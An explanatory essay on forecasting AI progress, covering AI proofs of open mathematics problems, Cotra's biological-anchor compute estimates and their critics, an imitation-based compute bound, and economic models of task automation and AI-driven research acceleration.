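There is a mathematical reason not to expect a general formula. If one gave an upper limit on the length of any statement's shortest proof, a computer could decide whether the statement has a proof by checking every possible proof up to that length. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for all statements, even just those about whole numbers. Good estimates are still possible for the particular problems mathematicians care about, but they would need information beyond the statement's length.

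The amount of searching depends on which proof the solver finds. With ten plausible options at each step, every extra step multiplies the search by ten, as in the simplified chess game. An idea that shortens the proof by ten steps therefore makes the search ten billion times smaller. Someone who doesn't yet have the idea can't account for that reduction in a forecast.

The unit distance problem, for example, asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that its model had disproved this, using ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant field. No amount of work could have proved the conjecture, because it was false. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood suggests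 that believing it was true probably held people back.

A reputation for difficulty can also discourage attempts, which Scientific American describes as a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. AI models seem to be affected too. In its prompt for one successful proof, OpenAI told the model not to dismiss the problem just because it was unsolved. According to Anthropic, Claude needed repeated encouragement to continue when it attempted the Riemann hypothesis in August.

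Open problems are a selected set, because people and machines have already solved the ones that yield to familiar methods. A model's success rate on a first pass through them can therefore be a poor guide to its rate on a second. Suppose 10% of a collection is easy for a model, which solves those problems 90% of the time, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 0.3%. A first pass would solve 9.3% of the collection, about the same share as in October. A second pass would solve only 1.3% of the remaining problems, and each success would take seven times as much computing.

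### Expert judgement and trial runs

Experts know more about a problem than its wording, but *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes mixed evidence on whether their difficulty ratings predict what AI can solve. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems that experts sort into tiers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3-mini did much better on the easiest tier than on the others. OpenAI, using its own set-up, reported only a slightly lower score on the hardest tier (over 28%) than on the whole collection (over 32%). Errors in the problems could also have affected the comparison, since Epoch AI later corrected 42% of them.

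A problem's importance seems to be an even worse guide. Leech and colleagues report that the October results include apparent proofs for 90 of an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems. The model succeeded on at least 18% of the listed problems it tried, compared with about 8% of the rest. OpenAI may have worked harder on the famous problems, but many of them were clearly within the model's ability.

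Trial runs have a better record, at least when the trial problem is closely related to the real one. OpenAI moved its agents to Navier–Stokes because they had just solved the Euler question, and the move succeeded within days. After the unit distance result, the company measured how its models' success rate changed with the amount of inference compute. These measurements can help determine how much compute to use on similar problems, but only after a model has solved one.

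A failed trial is harder to interpret. In August, Claude tried 650 ideas for the Riemann hypothesis, and none worked. On a second attempt, about 60 copies worked for a day and a half and raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic didn't expect those techniques to lead to a proof. It may well have been right, because Alpöge's timeline starts with a different result, which OpenAI published on 6 October. The August trial couldn't have shown how close the proof was, because a key idea didn't exist yet.

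Forecasts of when the proof would come were much too late. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. Forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem (one of seven with a $1 million reward) would be solved by the end of 2026. The forecast on the site Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July.

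Experts now disagree about how close anyone is to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most expect the answer to be no. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, wrote on 25 November that for the first time he felt a proof was not far off. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called VP ≠ VNP the year's most important complexity result so far. But in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he sees no good approach to P ≠ NP and stands by his old prediction that he won't live to see a proof. Mowshowitz reports that the betting odds of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week, which he considers an overreaction.

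In September, OpenAI's agents tried all the open Millennium problems before the company moved them to Navier–Stokes. They failed to solve either P versus NP or the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis was solved eleven weeks later, so their failure on P versus NP is very weak evidence about how long that problem will stay open.

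## Forecasts of the compute needed to do all human work

The largest task anyone has tried to forecast is all human work, or at least all mental work. No formula gives the compute needed, and nobody can measure it because no machine has done all this work yet. Forecasters have instead based their estimates on the human brain, on how long a model can write before a reader notices that it isn't a person, or on the tasks AI can already do.

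### Six biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released the best-known of these forecasts, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), in September 2020. She asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She warned that many of the numbers could still change.

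Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train one with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI summarises the six biological comparisons, or anchors, that she used:

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on lessons of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
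| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with lessons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with lessons of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

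A common estimate is that the human brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, which adds up to about 10²⁴ FLOP over the first 32 years of life. Cotra's median estimate based on a human lifetime is ten thousand times higher, partly because engineered systems are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For her estimate based on evolution, she assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

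For the three horizon anchors, the training compute is roughly

*F* × *H* × *n*

where *F* is the compute the model uses to process one second of experience, *H* is the length of a lesson in seconds, and *n* is the number of lessons, which grows with the size of the network. Cotra called *H* the effective horizon length. It is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A model that guesses the next word finds out at once, while a manager may wait a year to learn whether a strategy worked. Each step from short to medium to long makes lessons a thousand times longer and raises Cotra's median about 300-fold. She considered *H* the largest source of uncertainty.

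Cotra then estimated when someone could afford each amount. After rapid growth up to 2025, she expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Together, these trends would increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year. This gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

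### The objection to comparing AI with brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that biology gives forecasters almost no useful information about how much compute human-level AI would need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive as soon as computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently. He thought people find comparisons of computation more convincing than comparisons of energy only because they don't know how either a brain or a future AI turns computation into thought.

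Yudkowsky wrote that the date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware exists, how much researchers know, and how much hardware AI needs at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. Because researchers rarely lose knowledge, the amount of hardware needed keeps falling. An estimate of that amount based on today's methods is therefore likely to be too high, and widening the error bars equally on both sides doesn't fix that. Cotra's date was exactly 30 years away, which matches Platt's law, a half-joking rule Yudkowsky cited that every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away.

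Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the forecast was meant mainly as a loose upper bound. His reasoning was that by the time someone can afford to train transformative AI by brute force, someone will probably have built it, by that method or a cheaper one. He quotes Cotra making the same point. She expected her model to overestimate the chances of transformative AI in the next few years, when data, testing or regulation might cause delays, and to underestimate them in the long run. But she also treated the result as a rough central estimate, so Yudkowsky had reason to criticise it as one.

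Karnofsky also thought Platt's law fitted past forecasts poorly. His own median forecast was 40 years away, and some people who used Cotra's report had medians of 15 years or less. He found Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive compared with the usual view at the time, that human-level AI was far off.

An upper bound holds only if the brute-force method would work, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3, performing like a GPT-4 "but not much better". Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-4 with closely related networks, but they also added reinforcement learning, so their progress isn't a clean test of his view.

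### How the assumptions fared

Yudkowsky was right that the estimate would probably be too late, but so far this is because the kinds of progress Cotra was already modelling have been faster than she expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) finds that she was close on spending and the price of compute. Her main error was in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she expected. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with her forecast of 3.6-fold.

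Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance on ImageNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can test their ideas directly on ImageNet, but nobody could yet train a transformative model to see what helped. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the forecast. Later studies found that compute requirements fall faster for harder targets.

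The newer rates let us estimate how close developers are to each anchor. A leading model takes about 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If algorithms have improved threefold a year for six years, training it with 2020 methods would take about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is more than the median for the lifetime anchor. The table shows how long developers would take to reach the other anchors, assuming steady growth.

| Anchor | Years from late 2026 at 10.7× a year | At 2.5× a year, Cotra's rate after 2025 |
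|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 3 | 8 |
| Genome | 4 | 11 |
| Medium horizon | 5 | 14 |
| Long horizon | 8 | 21 |
| Evolution | 12 | 31 |

At the faster rate, the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are only five years apart, although the long-horizon median requires 100,000 times as much compute. The growth rate affects the dates more than the choice of anchor does. But developers can't multiply their budgets by 3.5 every year for long, so the later dates in the faster column are probably too early. The starting point is also uncertain. If algorithms have improved tenfold a year since 2020, a leading model has already reached the short-horizon median.

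Astral Codex Ten considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses the length of a training example with the length of the tasks a model can learn to do. Models learn mostly by predicting the next token and by solving problems whose answers a program can check, yet the best models now complete half of METR's tasks that take people 27 hours. If short training examples can teach long tasks, the lower anchors become more plausible. However, METR's tasks are unusually well specified, and learning to run a company may still require training examples that take longer.

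Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress as single fixed values. The model spread its estimate of the compute needed over more than 13 orders of magnitude but hardly varied the rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the most important input.

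### A bound from imitation

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) based their estimate on a test of imitation instead of on the brain. If an expert can't tell a model's work from a professional's, even after reading a great deal of it, the model must be at least as competent as the professional. But a model can be competent without imitating people, just as a program can play excellent chess that looks nothing like a person's. The compute needed for imitation is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

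The bound comes from a language model's loss. The part that a perfect model would avoid, *D*, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of real text. It is also the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities and can spot every discrepancy. Human judges miss most of this evidence and need *S* times as many tokens. Ignoring the judge's occasional mistakes, the number of tokens needed to reach confidence *γ* is about

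*k* = *S* × ln(*γ* / (1 − *γ*)) / *D*

For 90% confidence, the logarithm is 2.2. DeepMind's Chinchilla, the model behind the scaling law that Barnett and Besiroglu use, has a *D* of about 0.25. A judge 50 times slower than the ideal would need about 440 tokens, or roughly 330 words, to identify Chinchilla's writing.

To fool the judge for longer, a developer has to reduce *D*. Under Chinchilla's scaling law, *D* halves each time compute grows about 90-fold, so a model needs about three million times the compute to stay convincing for ten times as long. Staying convincing for 21,000 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper, would take about 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP. That is close to Cotra's medium-horizon median, though at least partly by chance.

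The answer is extremely sensitive to *k* and *S*. Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses by Epoch AI's staff, who put the required length, *k*, between about 3,000 and 142,000 tokens (the 15th and 85th percentiles), a range that changes the compute by nearly 11 orders of magnitude. Their range for *S*, from about 10 to 289, changes it by another nine to ten. Their forecast is no narrower than Cotra's, which they criticise for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude.

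The method's advantage is that researchers can test it. They could show volunteers a text one word at a time, ask them to stop when they are 90% sure whether a person wrote it, and use the results to estimate *S*. They could also apply the method to chess or Go and compare the predicted compute with what programs needed. As of 2023, Barnett and Besiroglu had not run such tests.

The method also relies on extending a scaling law over ten or more orders of magnitude. Near the end of that range, the calculation requires a *D* of about 0.005, so an error of 0.01 in the estimated loss of a perfect model would make the result meaningless. The bound may also be far too high, because developers now use reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions whether or not they resemble a person's. A model could therefore become good enough for most office work while its writing remained easy to tell from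 a person's.

### Tasks that AI learns one after another

AI won't learn every job at once, but the anchors and the imitation test each give a single threshold. In a 2023 model, Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, estimated both the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and the amount needed for 100%. His central guess was about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods for 100%, and 10,000 times less for 20%.

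AI crosses a gap of that size in 3.9 years if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or in 7.2 years if it grows 3.6-fold. Davidson expected AI to speed this up by helping to improve chips and algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox ran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements in place of Davidson's inputs and got about 2030.

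Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds an economy in which investors decide how much to spend on chips and research, which increase effective compute. More training compute raises the share of tasks AI can do, and more inference compute raises the number of AI workers that can do them. Their output pays for further investment. Users enter the amount of compute needed for full automation, so the model can work out the consequences of that number but can't provide evidence for it. In an optional setting, investors are unsure of the number and revise their estimates as AI improves, which usually makes them invest more cautiously.

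*GATE* also lets users choose how easily one task can substitute for another, which affects how much the last few unautomated tasks limit output. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks at almost no cost, and people concentrate on the remaining 10%. If the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold. With the degree of substitution in *GATE*, it can rise at most about 370-fold.

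The model leaves out data shortages and assumes that the list of tasks never changes. It also assumes that tasks differ only in how much compute they need, so a physical job and an intellectual one with the same requirement would become automatable at the same time.

### How the spread of tasks changes the date

These results depend heavily on how the difficult tasks are distributed. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) describes this distribution for AI research with a simple model. He assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon *h* and none beyond it, and that the share of working hours in longer tasks falls as *h*⁻ᵏ. Each doubling of the horizon then removes a fixed fraction of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli's central estimate for *k* is 1.31, with a range from 0.52 to 1.87.

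Suppose AI can do 20% of the work today, ten times the effective compute makes the horizon four times as long, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The table shows what it would take for AI to do 99% of it.

| *k* | Remaining human work removed by each doubling | Doublings needed | Effective compute needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 12.2 | 6.1 orders of magnitude | 3.6 years |
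| 1.31 | 60% | 4.8 | 2.4 orders of magnitude | 1.4 years |
| 1.87 | 73% | 3.4 | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 1.0 year |

Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude falls within this range. All three rows start from the same AI and the same trend, but the compute needed differs by a factor of more than 20,000. None ever reaches 100%, because this kind of distribution always leaves some longer tasks.

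Tadepalli estimated the central value of *k* from 96 of METR's test tasks. METR chose those tasks to measure AI, and long ones are expensive to build, so long tasks may be rarer in this set than in real work. A random sample of the projects people do in a laboratory or an office would be much better evidence.

AI companies may already have some of the data needed to estimate *k*. Tadepalli describes a study in which Anthropic sorted its work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic published only totals. If a company repeated such a survey as its models improved, it could estimate *k* directly. For example, if the share of work that needs people fell from 60% to 10% while the horizon grew tenfold, *k* would be ln(6)/ln(10), or 0.78. Much less data is available outside AI companies. Epoch AI wrote in 2023 that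 data on how AI was improving was missing for the vast majority of the economy's tasks.

### Reasoning from difficulty instead of trends

Without such data, forecasters have to choose between extending the trends they can measure and reasoning about how hard the other tasks are. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, prefers the second approach for any task AI can't yet do. He mainly argues that people who start from current abilities tend to imagine a better version of current AI. In 2013 Frey and Osborne argued that computers could do a task only if a programmer could specify the procedure. A list of AI's abilities that Andrew Ng published in 2016 mentions neither programming nor mathematics.

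Erdil's most important example is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, Acemoglu assumes that language models could affect 20% of tasks, that companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, and that each automated task would become about 15% cheaper. Multiplying these gives a gain of less than 1%. Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for slightly better language models, but it leaves out the value of tasks that AI will learn to do during the decade.

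He instead takes the brain as proof that human-level ability is possible with 10¹⁵ FLOP a second to run, 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a person's lifetime of data. At the H100 rent and utilisation used earlier, chips that fast cost about $5 an hour, and 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million. Developers can already afford both, so he concludes that they lack a good enough learning algorithm.

Erdil estimates that evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP to find an algorithm capable of all human work. Developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP so far, and he expects that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the total is now 10³⁰ and every order of magnitude from there to 10⁴⁵ is equally likely to be enough, this growth would cover 3 of the remaining 15, giving developers a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm by 2030. He halves this because the model may be wrong, but argues that the true chance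 is above 10% because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more training and inference.

This calculation has the same weakness Yudkowsky found in Cotra's. Nobody has evidence that every order of magnitude is equally likely, and engineers don't search the way evolution does. The brain shows that a better algorithm exists, but it is little help in predicting when anyone will find it. If the upper limit were Cotra's 10⁴¹, the chance would be 27% before halving.

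Since Erdil wrote, extrapolating either the faster of METR's 2025 trends or Epoch AI's scale of general capability has also produced good forecasts for 2026. But both cover tasks AI could already partly do, and Erdil agrees that extrapolation is often more reliable for such tasks. His reasoning did better at predicting which difficult skills AI would gain early. He expected scientific reasoning to be more exposed to automation than economists thought, and AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 support this view.

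### Ability and cost in AI research

Automating AI research is especially important because it could speed up everything else. Earlier models of this feedback treated research effort as a single quantity, which implied that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one, just as enough first-year students could replace a leading researcher. Tadepalli avoids this problem by separating capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) from efficiency (research output per unit of compute on those tasks).

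Progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people only if efficiency and capability both improved fast enough to offset new ideas becoming harder to find. If only efficiency improved, the tasks that still needed people would eventually hold back progress. If only capability improved, developers would have to spread the same AI workforce over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli measures each with a ratio that must exceed 1:

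efficiency returns = *g*ᵥ / *g*ᵣ

capability returns = *k* × *s* × *g*ₕ / ((1 − *σ*) × *g*ᵣ)

Here *g*ᵥ, *g*ᵣ and *g*ₕ are the yearly growth rates of efficiency, research staff and time horizons. The term *s* is the fraction of horizon growth that comes from better software, and *σ* measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. The growth rates are logarithmic, so if staff numbers grow 2.36-fold a year, *g*ᵣ is 0.86.

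| | Baseline | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The table summarises 200,000 simulations that vary the inputs within ranges from published research. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of them. Tadepalli stresses that 49% isn't the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the data are too weak to estimate that probability.

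The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and all the other inputs together for 24%. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none accelerated. Among the fifth with the fastest, 85% did. Dividing other published rates by the same growth in staff shows how much depends on which one is right:

| Estimate of efficiency progress | Gain per year | Efficiency returns |
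|---|---|---|
| Only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09× | 0.10 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, fixed data | 1.6× | 0.55 |
| Tadepalli's baseline | 2.5× | 1.07 |
| Falling prices of open-weight models | 3.2× | 1.36 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2.7 |

Only the estimate from prices measures the cost of running models, which limits how many AI researchers a company can use. Tadepalli's baseline relies mainly on this estimate but also draws on three estimates from training. The other rows use only estimates from training. Tadepalli's figure for horizon growth is slightly out of date. METR's November measurements would raise the capability returns to about 4.1, but this makes no difference where efficiency is the constraint.

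The model's largest omission is the compute needed for experiments. Many past improvements in algorithms needed larger machines or more trial runs. If that continues, efficiency would improve more slowly with a fixed stock of chips, and a forecast based on historical rates would overstate the chance of acceleration. The model may also understate that chance, because it treats an AI with better judgement than any person about what to study as only a more efficient worker, which may leave out some of its effect on the direction of research. The model also never reaches full automation, which some forecasters expect within a few years.

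Tadepalli suggests that a government trying to slow AI progress should target efficiency before capability. In the model's baseline, reducing the efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent acceleration. But efficiency gains also make AI cheaper for everyone else, so such a policy would delay when many tasks become routine.
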